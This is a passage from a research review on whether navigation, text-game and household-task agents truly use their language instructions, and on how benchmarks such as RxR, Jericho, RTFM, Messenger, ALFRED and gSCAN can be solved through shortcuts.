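In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) object that masking studies usually score whole episodes, in which one wrong turn can spoil everything that follows. They also note that a masking study by Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) reached different conclusions from the one by Zhu, Qi and colleagues. To test one decision at a time, they cut RxR routes and instructions short, moved the agent along the shortened route, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next move. They then repeated this with a sentence added to the instruction, such as "Turn right and walk forward". They used only places where at least one available move fitted the added sentence and others did not.

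HAMT responded strongly to instructions to turn. An instruction to turn left raised the probability of moving left by 0.38, and the equivalent increase for right was 0.44. The effect for "forward" was only 0.16, in part because the agent already tended to go forward. About a third of the moves in its training routes were within 15 degrees of straight ahead. An instruction to walk towards a nearby object raised the probability of moving in that direction by just 0.07.

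The object sentences did affect how often the agent stopped. Without an added sentence, it stopped 65% of the time, since its instruction had ended. With "Walk towards the" and an object added, it stopped 37% of the time. HAMT had evidently learned to keep going when given such a sentence, but it seldom went towards the named object. When it moved, its errors resembled those of a simple rule that prefers to go forward.

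Yang and colleagues also compared HAMT with EnvDrop, an older and less successful agent. The average probability of a correct move rose from 27% with EnvDrop to 44% with HAMT for turns, but only from 11% to 12% for named objects. The small gain for objects seems to conflict with the large losses from masking nouns. One possible explanation is that the nouns in a full route description include words like "hallway" and "stairs", which help describe the shape of the route, while the added sentences named things like chairs and cushions.

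### Navigators built on vision-language models

Newer agents reach the goal far more often, but researchers still commonly report scores that ignore the route. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present StereoNav, which succeeds in 81.1% of episodes in new houses on the free-movement version of Room-to-Room. They report its final distance from the goal, its success rate, whether it passed near the goal at any point, and its SPL. They say these measures cover path fidelity, but none compares the agent's path with the one described in the instruction.

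StereoNav also receives the approximate or exact location of the goal, shown as a red point in its camera images. In a simplified version of the system, this marker alone raised success from 34.4% to 52.3% on part of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues intend the marker to help with vague instructions, but the gain also confirms how much knowing the goal's location can improve an agent's success rate, without any more information about the route.

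Makowski and colleagues, whose study of four navigators found that all of them respond to every type of input, measured that response with a score first developed for robot-arm policies. They alter part of the input and compare the next few moves the agent predicts with those it predicted before. For *h* moves, the score is

δ = (1/*h*) Σ [MSE(*a*, *ã*) + λ · angle(φ, φ̃)].

*a* and φ are the agent's position and heading after each move, and *ã* and φ̃ are the same quantities after the alteration. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two positions, and λ puts turns on the same scale as steps forward. The score is zero if the agent makes the same moves in both cases. A word's importance is the average score over all deletions that included it.

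The researchers took 100 decision points and deleted one, three or five words of the instruction at a time. The deletions changed nothing in 2.8% of samples for the agent NaVILA, 20.4% for DualVLN, 32.4% for CorrectNav and 48.2% for AwareVLN. An agent that reacts more often is not necessarily more obedient, because it may be reacting to words that are irrelevant to its next move. NaVILA almost always reacted, but its most influential word was in the part of the instruction relevant to the next move only 34% of the time, the lowest figure of the four. CorrectNav reacted less often, but its most influential word was relevant 51% of the time.

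Makowski and colleagues suggest that AwareVLN reconstructs the missing words from their context. If "stairs" is missing from "go down the stairs", the remaining words are still enough when there is a staircase ahead. But an agent that ignored its instruction would also show no change, as would one that followed its instruction in a corridor with only one way to go. A score of zero does not distinguish these cases. The agents also choose among only four actions (forward, left, right and stop), so a deletion can make an agent less certain without changing its move.

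Replacing words with their opposites makes reconstruction harder because the altered text gives wrong directions. The researchers did this to a growing share of each instruction, starting with its first words, while moving the agent along the correct route. The later decisions of CorrectNav and DualVLN stayed stable until the changes reached later parts of the text, as expected if these agents use the part describing their current position. NaVILA reacted mainly near the start of a route, so it seems to take its initial direction from the instruction and then rely mostly on what it sees. AwareVLN depended on the text more at the end of a route than at the start, and its behaviour at the end was unstable for reasons the researchers could not identify.

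An input's effect on single decisions can also be a poor guide to how much an agent needs it over a whole route. When Makowski and colleagues blurred the agents' stored images, AwareVLN's predicted moves changed less than CorrectNav's. But with 90% of those images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate over complete routes fell from 58.2% to 15.7%, while CorrectNav's fell from 56.0% to 35.8% because it was better able to recover using its other inputs.

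## 2019–2021: Game-playing agents that did not need to read

A text adventure has no pictures. The game prints a description of the surroundings, the player types a command such as "move rug", and the game prints what happens. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether playing well requires understanding the text by replacing every text with a meaningless code.

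The experiments used 12 games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures written for people. The agent, DRRN, learned from reward. It used recurrent networks to encode each possible command and the current description, including the player's location and possessions, then estimated how much future score each command would bring. The game software supplied a list of valid commands, so the agent did not have to compose them.

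In the coded version, a hash function turned each text into a number, which seeded a random vector generator. The same text always gave the same vector, but two texts that differed by one word gave unrelated vectors. Another version kept the wording of the commands and shortened each description to the name of the location. Each version trained on one game at a time for 100,000 steps. The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes for five of the games, and the average for all 12.

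| Game | Words | Hashes | Location name only | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 39.4 | 35.5 | 29 | 350 |
| Zork III | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7 |
| Detective | 290 | 290 | 86.3 | 360 |
| Deephome | 57 | 58 | 8.5 | 300 |
| Pentari | 26.5 | 51.9 | 21.7 | 70 |
| Average of 12 games, as a share of the maximum | 21% | 25% | 12% | 100% |

The hashed agent did worse than the original only on Zork I. Most of its lead in average score comes from Pentari, so the two agents are better described as equal.

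### Why a hash is enough

The agent plays the same game repeatedly from the same starting point, and in these experiments a fixed random seed made the same commands lead to the same results. It has to find a good sequence of commands and remember which one worked in which situation. A hash of the game's text identifies a situation as well as the text itself does. The location name is a poor label because many situations share it. In Zork I, for example, the living room has the same name before and after the player moves the rug. On most games, the agent with only location names sometimes scored as high as the others but could not do so reliably.

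A person could not play the hashed game, because people avoid jumping off a cliff by knowing what "cliff" means. The agent can learn by jumping, losing and starting again. Hashing may even help the agent, because it gives similar texts unrelated vectors. In Zork I, going underground without a lantern is fatal, yet the descriptions with and without one are almost identical. A network that encodes similar texts similarly will tend to value the same command equally in both situations.

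The hashed agent needs the text to tell situations apart, but it makes no use of what the words mean. Its score, like that of a single-modality baseline, shows only what the games require. To find out whether the word-reading agent had learned more, Yao and colleagues froze the text encoders trained on Zork I and retrained the rest of the network on Zork III. The hashed agent scored about 0.3 points and the word-reading agent even less, so nothing the word-reading agent had learned about words helped it in a closely related game. A version with an extra training task, working out which command led from one description to the next, scored about 1 point.

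Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, argued that meaning matters after all. When they gave the word-reading agent an additional hash of the whole game state, it averaged 36% of the maximum score on six games. Without the word encoders, it averaged 21%. However, the plain hashed agent of 2021 had averaged 34% on the same games. It hashed the latest message, the possessions and the location separately, so two situations with the same possessions still shared part of their code. A single hash of the whole state changes completely when any detail changes, such as a window opening. The drop to 21% therefore shows that an agent needs some way to apply experience from one situation to similar ones, which is a weaker requirement than understanding words.

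An earlier experiment shows a related problem with measuring the benefit of text. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), an agent playing the strategy game Civilization won 53.7% of its games within 100 steps with the manual and 17.3% without any text. It won 40.3% with randomised text, so more than half of the manual's apparent benefit did not require the real manual.

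### RTFM: new rules in every episode

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduced a game that an agent cannot win consistently by remembering earlier episodes. The game, Read to Fight Monsters, randomly assigns monsters to teams and selects which weapons beat which monsters, then gives the agent a document containing these rules. There are more than two million possible sets of rules, and the test games share none of their assignments with the training games.

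In one episode, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a "fanatical" sword and an "arcane" hammer. According to the document, goblins belong to the Order of the Forest and fanatical weapons beat fire monsters. The agent must pick up the sword and attack the goblin while avoiding the bat. It loses if it attacks the bat or fights the goblin with the hammer. In the next episode, the goblin may belong to another team and the sword may be useless against fire.

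An agent that ignores the text has to choose one of two weapons and one of two monsters at random. Only one of the four combinations wins, so it would win 25% of games on average. If it identifies the right monster but still picks a weapon at random, it would win 50%.

The researchers gave the text to every model they trained. On the simplest version of the game, with unfamiliar rules, a convolutional network won 25%, no better than an agent without the text. FiLM, a network that uses the text to adjust how it processes the grid, won 49%. The researchers' own model, txt2π, also uses the grid to select the relevant parts of the text, and it won 83%. With parts of the model removed, txt2π also won 49%, typically by taking a random weapon to the right monster. Models can therefore settle into partial reading, because it doubles the win rate and further progress requires combining several more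 facts.

The full version adds moving monsters, larger teams and more varied wording. After training on progressively harder versions, txt2π won between 43% and 55% of games with new rules, while people won consistently.

### Messenger: names without labels

RTFM's grid contains the word "goblin", the same word the document uses. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removed this overlap. In its game, Messenger, arbitrary symbols stand for the people, animals and objects. People wrote the descriptions, and they might call the same thing an "airplane", a "jet" or a "flying machine". The agent has to learn from reward alone which words go with which symbol.

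*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) gives an example of a game whose manual describes a plane that is moving away and carries a message, a researcher who stands still and is the goal, and a ferry that chases the agent and is an enemy. To win, the agent must catch the plane and then go to the researcher without touching the ferry. In another game, the same three symbols could move in the same way while the researcher has the message and the plane is the enemy. The two games would look identical on the grid and differ only in their manuals.

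If every assignment of roles were equally common, an agent that ignored the manual would find the message first in one game out of three and then choose the goal correctly half the time, so it would win at most about 17% of games. In the first and easiest stage, nothing moves and a single contact decides the game, so guessing wins 33% of games.

In the training games, however, dogs, birds and fish appear only with one another, as do mages, swords and orbs. These two trios allow 12 role assignments in total, but the training games use only four. Without reading, an agent that memorised one assignment for each trio would win at least half of the training games with these trios, provided that the four assignments came up equally often. Such memorising hurts an agent in the test games, because no entity that is the message or the goal in a test game has that role in training.

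The win rates, in per cent, were as follows. In stage 2, things move and the agent has to complete the whole delivery.

| Model | Information about roles | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, test | Stage 2, training | Stage 2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-ID | List of symbols, no text | 89 | 18 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| txt2π | Manual | 98 | 2.5 | 94 | 0.3 |
| EMMA | Manual | 88 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| O-Map | Manual, with each sentence matched to its symbol | 97 | 97 | 96 | 87 |

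G-ID receives a list showing which symbol has which role, so it is not a true text-free agent. In principle this list is all it needs to win the test games, but it won fewer stage 1 games than guessing would have, and txt2π did far worse. Scores below the guessing rate suggest that the models applied roles memorised in training. txt2π may have used the manual to recognise which training game it was playing, without learning what the sentences said about each symbol. In *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021), another model that received the manual won none of its stage 1 test games, having learned associations such as the dog always carrying the message. The best variant won 31%, about the guessing rate.

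EMMA, the model that Hanjie and colleagues designed for the game, makes this kind of memorising harder. It uses each symbol to find the matching sentence, then replaces the symbol with an encoding of that sentence, so the part of the network that chooses moves must rely mainly on descriptions of roles. Stage 3 adds enemies that look like the message carrier and the goal and differ from them only in how they move. On this stage, EMMA won 10% of test games, compared with 84% for people.

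### Same scene, different text, different action

These games suggest that tests and training data give an agent a reason to read when the same visible situation requires different actions under different texts. The text adventures don't do this, since each situation in a game always has the same best command. In RTFM, by contrast, the grid leaves four equally likely combinations of weapon and monster, or two bits of uncertainty about what to do, which only the text can resolve. In Messenger, three symbols would leave log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits if all six assignments of roles were equally common, but only one bit if training included just two of them.

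Even when the rule holds, a network may fail to learn to read, as the convolutional network in RTFM did. The variety of texts probably matters too. The txt2π design won 83% of games with new rules in RTFM, which has millions of sets of rules, but only 2.5% of stage 1 test games in Messenger, which has 44 training games. Messenger is also harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The rule also applies to gSCAN and ReaSCAN, two grid-world tests of new word combinations, and to recent robot tests that state a condition for success only in words.

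Researchers can easily lose the reshuffling when they adapt a test. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) used a version of RTFM with the same manual in every episode. An agent trained by reward could learn that manual's rules by trial and error, so a good score on this version would not show that it had read the manual.

### Later results

The simplest version of RTFM is close to solved: in experiments by Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, a model with added memory won 99.2% of its test games. In *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to stop an agent from relying on fixed roles by penalizing it during training for how much its internal description of a thing revealed about the thing's identity. After training on the simplest version and then on the hardest small-grid version, the agent won 86% of games,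 compared with 40% for txt2π.

Messenger remains difficult. Peng and colleagues' agent won 76% of test games in stage 2 and 32% in stage 3. Nguyen and Lee's agent, which learns to predict how the game will unfold, won 100% in stage 1, 51.6% in stage 2 and 35% in stage 3. An unfamiliar combination of movements is a more likely cause of the weak stage 2 result than fixed roles in the training data, which Nguyen and Lee suggest contributed. The agent won 96.6% on a development set that also had new roles but kept the familiar combination of movements. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) had shown another agent, Dynalang, making progress on stage 3 in training, but when Nguyen and Lee retrained it, it failed on unseen games.

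Researchers still train agents on one Jericho game at a time, as *PriorZero* (2026) does with Zork I and three others. The agents in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) scored 44 on Zork I and 280 to 295 on Detective. The hashed agent of 2021 scored 35.5 on Zork I and 290 on Detective, so scores in this range do not show that an agent reads, although the training conditions differ.

General-purpose language models now play these games without training on them first, for instance in *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of 25 classic text adventures. Such a model has no stored values from thousands of earlier attempts, so it has to base its first moves on the text or on what it already knows. *Playing With AI* (2026) tests such models on Zork I and presents this as a way to measure problem-solving separately from memorisation, but acknowledges that their training data may include descriptions or walkthroughs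 of the game, which would let a model score points by recalling a published solution.

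## 2019–2026: Household tasks with the goal alone and with step-by-step instructions

In most navigation benchmarks, one instruction both sets the destination and describes the way there. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) separates the two for household tasks. It contains 8,055 demonstrations of chores in 120 simulated kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A planning program with full knowledge of each room produced the demonstrations, which average 50 actions. At least three people then watched a video of each demonstration and described it. Each person wrote one sentence for the goal, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and one instruction for each stage, such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right". Each demonstration has between six and seven stage instructions of about 12 words each.

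There are seven types of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two of the same kind somewhere, stacking objects and moving the stack, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in its place. The agent sees only the view from its own camera. To pick up, open or slice something, it has to mark the object's pixels in the image.

ALFRED measures success by the final state of the room. If the goal is to put a hot potato slice on the counter, any heated slice on any counter counts, however the agent got it there. A second score is the share of a task's conditions that the agent has met. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four conditions. People completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks in new homes.

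### Scores too low to fall

Shridhar and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the demonstrations, then retrained it with parts of its input missing, as in the single-modality baselines for navigation. The results on the validation tasks, in per cent, were:

| Input | Success, familiar homes | Conditions met, familiar homes | Conditions met, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no language | 0.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
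| Language, no images | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Images and goal | 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Images and steps | 2.3 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Images, goal and steps | 2.4 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| The same, also trained to estimate its progress | 3.7 | 10.0 | 6.9 |

In new homes, the plain network with all inputs succeeded in one of 821 episodes, and every other version had a success rate of zero.

The step-by-step instructions clearly helped in familiar homes, where the network without language completed none of 820 tasks and the network with instructions completed about 19. The goal sentence added almost nothing, alone or combined with the instructions. The best network had a 3.7% success rate, but it also had extra training, so that figure is not a fair measure of the goal's value.

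Shridhar and colleagues conclude that ALFRED requires both vision and language. Their scores support this for one network in familiar homes. In new homes the network failed even with all its inputs, so removing one could not lower its score.

A success rate of zero without language is also weak evidence of what a more capable agent could do. The demonstrations cover 2,685 combinations of task type, objects and room, or about 22 per room. An agent that could carry out all of them perfectly, but had to guess which one the person wanted, would succeed about 4.5% of the time. The best network succeeded less often than that even with full instructions, so its success rate alone would not have shown that it used them.

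The partial credit needs the same caution, because an agent can earn some without any language. The network without language met about 6% of the conditions, while an agent that acted at random met none. Shridhar and colleagues explain that the network interacted with objects familiar from training. In new homes it met 6.5%, compared with 6.9% for the best network, so an agent that was never told its task earned nearly as much partial credit there as the best network did.

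Because scores on whole tasks were near zero, the researchers also replayed each demonstration up to some stage and let the network attempt only the next one. Averaged over eight kinds of stage, and with a penalty for taking longer than the demonstrator, the best network scored 68% in familiar homes and the network without language scored 59%. In new homes they scored 46% and 30%. Language made no useful difference to heating things in familiar homes (85% with it, 87% without), since an agent holding a potato in front of a microwave needs little instruction about what to do next. It helped more with going to the next object (51% with it, 28% without), because the current image often doesn't make the destination clear.

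These differences nearly disappear over a whole task, which has 7.5 such stages on average. If each stage in new homes succeeded independently at the average rate, agents would complete about 0.3% of whole tasks with language and 0.01% without. That difference would be hard to detect in a test of 821 episodes.

### Keeping track of the current step

Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Are you doing what I say?*, asked whether agents use the right step at the right time. ALFRED records which step each action of a demonstration belongs to. Their boundary adherence score is the share of actions for which the step that most influences the network is also the step that the demonstrator was carrying out:

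B = (1/*T*) Σ 1[*f*(*t*) = *f*ₘ(*t*)], summed over the *T* actions.

Here *f*(*t*) is the demonstrator's step at action *t*, *f*ₘ(*t*) is the most influential step, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimated influence in two ways. The first uses attention, the weights the network uses to select words, and picks the step containing the word with the largest weight. The second uses gradients and picks the step containing the word whose encoding, if changed slightly, would most affect the training loss for that action.

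They also built a program counter, named after the part of a processor that stores the position of the current instruction. The counter *c* starts at 0, and after each action the network raises it by an amount between 0 and 1. The network then multiplies its attention to each word in step *p* by exp(−λ|*p* − *c*|), so words in steps further from *c* get less weight. It learns λ, which sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. An optional loss penalises the squared difference between the counter and the true step number.

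They tested the counter on MOCA, a stronger agent that chooses its actions and picks out objects in separate branches. The alignment scores below use attention.

| Agent | Alignment, familiar homes | Success, familiar homes | Alignment, new homes | Success, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.29 | – | 0.33 | – |
| Best network of Shridhar and colleagues | 0.59 | 3.7% | 0.35 | 0.0% |
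| MOCA | 0.45 | 19.2% | 0.44 | 3.8% |
| MOCA with counter | 0.43 | 16.6% | 0.42 | 1.7% |
| MOCA with counter and extra loss | 0.78 | 19.5% | 0.72 | 3.9% |
| MOCA given the true step number | 0.99 | 6.2% | 0.99 | 0.5% |

In familiar homes, MOCA was less well aligned with the steps than the older network but succeeded five times as often. Success also depends on recognising objects and getting within reach of them, and a large improvement in those skills could outweigh worse use of the steps. The attention score is also an imperfect measure, because the network encodes each word together with its neighbours, so a word in step three can carry information about step four. When MOCA received the true step number, its attention score was almost perfect but its gradient score was only 0.74, which suggests that information was crossing between steps.

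Chiang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that better alignment improves performance. The counter with its extra loss raised alignment from 0.45 to 0.78 in familiar homes, but the gain in success over MOCA's published result was only two or three episodes out of 820.

The true step number did far more harm than the counter did good, and the researchers do not explain why. If the number followed the timing of the demonstration, an agent that fell behind would have moved on to the next step too early. Another possible cause is that the steps depend on one another. *Are We There Yet?* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Walk to the counter" followed by "Pick up the knife", where the agent has to know about the knife to stop at the right part of the counter. The paper's own agent carried out one step at a time, but the module that estimated the direction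 of its destination also read the next step. An agent that looks ahead like this would lose points on boundary adherence even though it was making good use of its instructions.

### From a sentence to a task type and objects

The most successful agents in new homes soon stopped relying on step-by-step instructions. *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) divided the work among separate modules, the first of which turns a goal sentence, such as "Put a large clean knife on the counter", into a short form.

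1. A text classifier assigns the sentence to one of the seven task types, here cleaning an object and putting it somewhere.
2. Further classifiers fill in the object (knife), the destination (countertop), whether the object needs slicing (no) and whether the task involves a movable container (no).
3. A hand-written template for that task type supplies the plan: pick up the knife, put it in the sink, turn the tap on, turn it off, pick up the knife, put it on the countertop.

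The rest of the system builds a map from the camera images, uses the surrounding furniture to predict where a small object is likely to be, and moves there by fixed rules. Writing the templates took less than 20 minutes.

FILM uses its instruction, and would carry out a different plan if the instruction were for a mug or a heated apple. But the form it fills in from the instruction has no field for "large", and the agent never reads the instruction again after filling it in.

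In test homes the agents had not seen, FILM succeeded in 24.5% of tasks from the goal sentence alone, while ABP, the best earlier agent that read the step-by-step instructions, succeeded in 15.4%. In familiar homes, ABP led by 44.6% to 25.8%. In *Prompter*, Inoue and Ohashi (2022) suspect that some agents trained directly on demonstrations remember where the large furniture stands in familiar homes, since it never moves.

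FILM's success in new homes rose to 26.5% when Min and colleagues appended the steps to the text that its classifiers read. The steps could help FILM recognise the task type or an object, but it could not follow them as directions. The two-point gain therefore measures how much the extra text helped FILM fill in the same form.

Poor vision limited FILM much more than poor language understanding did. In validation homes it had not seen before, perfect depth and object recognition raised its success rate from 20.1% to 55.1%, while step-by-step instructions raised it only to 20.6%.

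### Goal-only agents up to 2026

Inoue and Ohashi kept FILM's parser and improved how the agent moves. Leaving a margin of 10 centimetres around obstacles, instead of the 20 the simulated robot needs, cut their agent's success in new validation homes from 50.2% to 28.9%. Every agent in the table below gained far less than that from step-by-step instructions. The figures for HiTUT come from Min and colleagues. Those for LGS-RPA, CAPEAM and DISCO, which also plan and act in separate modules, come from *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026). *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent that uses a language model to check and revise its plan. All figures in the table are success rates in new test homes.

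| Agent | Goal only | Goal and steps | Gain from steps, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTUT | 11.1% | 13.9% | 2.8 |
| FILM | 24.5% | 26.5% | 2.0 |
| LGS-RPA | 27.8% | 35.4% | 7.6 |
| Prompter | 41.5% | 45.3% | 3.8 |
| CAPEAM | 43.7% | 46.1% | 2.4 |
| RePlan-Bot | 44.8% | 47.6% | 2.8 |
| DISCO | 54.7% | 56.5% | 1.8 |
| ESCAPE | 56.0% | 60.8% | 4.8 |

All eight agents did better with the steps, so the steps contain something useful. But goal-only success rose fivefold from HiTUT to ESCAPE, while the gain from the steps stayed below eight points. ESCAPE, which has the highest scores, still uses FILM's parser. It adds a better memory of where things are, and it picks up a suitable object that comes into reach on the way to another.

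Planners built on large language models replaced the hand-written templates with the models' general knowledge, at first with little success. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) lists goal-only results in new test homes. LLM-Planner, which received a few labelled examples, scored 13.4%, and Socratic Planner, which received none, scored 13.5%, both well below FILM. FLARE, also with a few examples, reached 32.6%, and AtomTree reached 41.2% without training on ALFRED's demonstrations.

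Zhai and colleagues discard the step-by-step instructions because people rarely spell out every stage of a chore. AtomTree's language model repeatedly decides whether to split the current goal into smaller ones or to act, based on what the agent is holding, which objects it has seen and which actions it has tried. Without the record of past objects and actions, the planner might plan to wash lettuce it had already washed. Adding this record raised success in new validation homes from 24.7% to 40.2%. The language model evidently could already plan most chores but lacked information about the current state of the room.

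### The same chores as text games

ALFWorld turns ALFRED's tasks into text adventures. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that plays them with very little information. Given the goal, the script searches the room in a fixed order, starting with the kinds of furniture where the object most often appears in the training games. At each stop, it checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it runs a template for the task type, much as FILM does. The script solved all 134 games in new rooms, whereas ALFWorld's expert program solved 90.3%.

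The script can find the object even without the description of the room. Trained agents usually receive a list of allowed commands, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on it only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained by reward solved 91.8% of the games normally and 74.6% when every description was blank. It solved 83.6% when the descriptions were intact but false "take" commands were added to the list, and 23.9% with both blank descriptions and false commands. As with the hashed text adventures of 2021, a high score does not show that the agent reads the descriptions of its surroundings.

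When Chen and Chen added a false location for the object to the same model's task, the model went there first in every game, and its success rate fell to 64.9%. Adding a true location raised the rate to 99.3%. The added words overrode the search order the model had learned in training, whereas a model relying on a scene shortcut would have ignored them.

### Whether the steps were an order

If the steps were to take the knife from the drawer and wash it in the left-hand sink, FILM would take the first knife it found and use the nearest sink, and ALFRED would still record a complete success. If the person meant the steps as orders, the agent has disobeyed most of them. This is the same fault as walking straight to the goal when the instruction describes a detour. Route scores exposed that fault in navigation, but ALFRED has no equivalent, since its path-weighted scores only compare the number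 of actions with the demonstrator's. Even ESCAPE's 60.8% is therefore not evidence that an agent can follow a list of steps.

The argument for skipping the steps rests on how they were written. The planning program started from a random arrangement of objects and chose which knife to use and how to reach it, and the annotators described what they saw it do. Their goal sentence said what the robot should accomplish. An agent that gets the same result another way has met that goal, and a person who knows how to wash a knife would skip the steps too. Since ALFRED scores only the outcome, treating the steps as optional is the more natural way to read its results.

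An agent should not drop words from the goal itself, even when it can succeed without them. Inoue and Ohashi acknowledge that FILM's parser discards colours and locations, so their agent picks at random among objects of the same kind, and that most ALFRED tasks do not penalise this. Because any cooked potato slice on any counter counts, Qian and colleagues designed ESCAPE to recognise kinds of object without telling individual ones apart. Zhai and colleagues describe how AtomTree infers that "the white table" is the dining table because it is the only table in the room. If there were two dining tables, the category name would not be enough to choose between them.

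The leniency also affects experiments that damage the instruction. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tests agents on ALFWorld goals cut down to keywords, so that "put a kettle in the shelf" becomes "kettle shelf". Those two words still name the object and its destination, which is nearly everything the game checks, so an agent that succeeds with them may have used its instruction fully. Testing whether an agent attends to the rest of a goal sentence would require, for example, a kitchen with a large knife and a small one, and a score that accepts only the large one. Testing whether it follows the steps would require scoring its actions as well as the result, as some robot tests of 2026 do.

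## 2020–2022: New word combinations in grid worlds that one word could solve

ALFRED seldom makes an agent choose between two objects of the same kind, such as two knives. gSCAN, a benchmark set on a small grid, includes competing objects and keeps some combinations of words out of training. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to test whether a network that has learned "yellow" and "square" from other commands can find a yellow square the first time a command asks for one.

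The grid has six by six cells and contains circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A typical command is "walk to the small red circle cautiously". The network receives the command and a list of each cell's contents, so it does not have to interpret an image. It outputs a sequence of actions, which counts as correct only if every action matches the demonstration.

Ruis and colleagues trained their networks on about 368,000 demonstrations and tested them on several held-out combination splits. Two of these concern colour and shape:

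- **Yellow squares.** In training, a yellow square is the target 16,725 times, but the command always calls it "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". The test commands add the word "yellow".
- **Red squares.** In training, red squares often appear in the grid but are never the target. In the test they always are.

A recurrent network (an LSTM) scored 97.7% on ordinary test commands, 55.0% on yellow squares and 23.5% on red squares. The yellow-square score is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 39 points, so the network did far better in some runs than in others.

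### How often one word is enough

*ReaSCAN* (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, 2021) identifies four faults in gSCAN that let an agent succeed without using the whole command. Word order is irrelevant because a command names only one object, so even scrambled as "circle red walk small" it has only one possible meaning. The held-out splits are supposed to test combinations of words, but often only one of those words is needed. The choice of distractors is biased, and few of them matter.

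For the yellow-square split, Wu and colleagues counted how often each word was needed. Both "yellow" and "square" were necessary in 62.7% of cases. The colour alone was enough in 25.2%, the shape alone in 10.6%, and either word by itself in 1.4%. An agent that reads only the colour can therefore identify the target with certainty in 26.6% of cases (25.2 + 1.4). Assuming exactly two candidates remained in every other case, guessing between them would raise its success rate to about 63%.

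gSCAN's rule for placing objects allows a closer estimate. For "walk to the yellow square", the grid contains the target and five other objects, drawn at random from the 11 remaining combinations of colour and shape. In 126 of the 462 possible draws (27%), no other object is yellow, which agrees well with the count by Wu and colleagues. One other object is yellow in 252 draws, and two are in 84. The same calculation for each word gives the following rates, assuming the agent guesses among the objects that fit what it has read and always walks correctly to its choice.

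| Words the agent uses | Certain of the target | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17% |
| "square" | 12% | 48% |
| "yellow" | 27% | 61% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

On average, fewer than half of the five distractors share the target's colour or shape. Either the colour word or the shape word alone is enough to rule out the rest.

The LSTM averaged 55% on yellow squares, less than an agent could score by reading only the colour, so this result is no evidence that the network combined the two words. But reading one word cannot produce a score near 100%. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) reached 99.9% on yellow squares with a transformer, which must have used both words.

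Ruis and colleagues found direct signs of partial reading in another split, which tests whether a model understands "small" as relative. In training, commands never call a circle of size 2 "small". In the test, a circle of that size is the smaller of two circles of the same colour, and the command calls it small. When the command also named the colour, the LSTM was right 53% of the time. It had apparently used the colour and shape to find the two circles, then picked one at random.

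### Whether the target stands out

An agent might also find the target without reading the command if the target looks different from everything else in the grid. Size words could make this possible. "The small yellow square" makes sense only if there is also a larger yellow square, so gSCAN always adds one. If the yellow squares were the only two objects with the same color and shape, an agent could ignore the command, look for the pair, pick one and be right half the time.

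The description of the generator suggests that an agent cannot identify the target from the grid alone when the command contains a size word. For these commands, the generator places two objects of different sizes for every combination of colour and shape that it uses. The grid then holds six pairs, or 12 objects, and the target's pair does not stand out from the other five. This is an inference from the published rule, but it fits the random-choice rate that Ruis and colleagues give for such commands, which is 8.3%, or one in 12.

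An agent could tell from the number of objects in the grid what kind of phrase to expect in the command, though not which words. The grid contains two objects if the command names only a shape, six if it names a colour and a shape, and 12 if it includes a size. With only two objects, an agent would also be right half the time without reading anything. There is a weaker clue when the command gives a size but no colour, as in "walk to the small square". The target has to be smaller than every other square, so an agent could limit its guesses to the smallest and largest object of each shape, which leaves at most six of the 12 objects.

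Few studies have directly tested visual salience on held-out combinations. The obvious test is to train a network on the grids without the commands, as a single-modality baseline. Ruis and colleagues instead compared their networks with random choice, which would miss any regularity that a trained network could exploit. Qiu and colleagues removed connections inside their network but still gave it the command. The placement rule makes a large effect of salience unlikely in the yellow-square split, where every command names a colour, but this is a calculation from the rule, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

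### Objects that were never the answer

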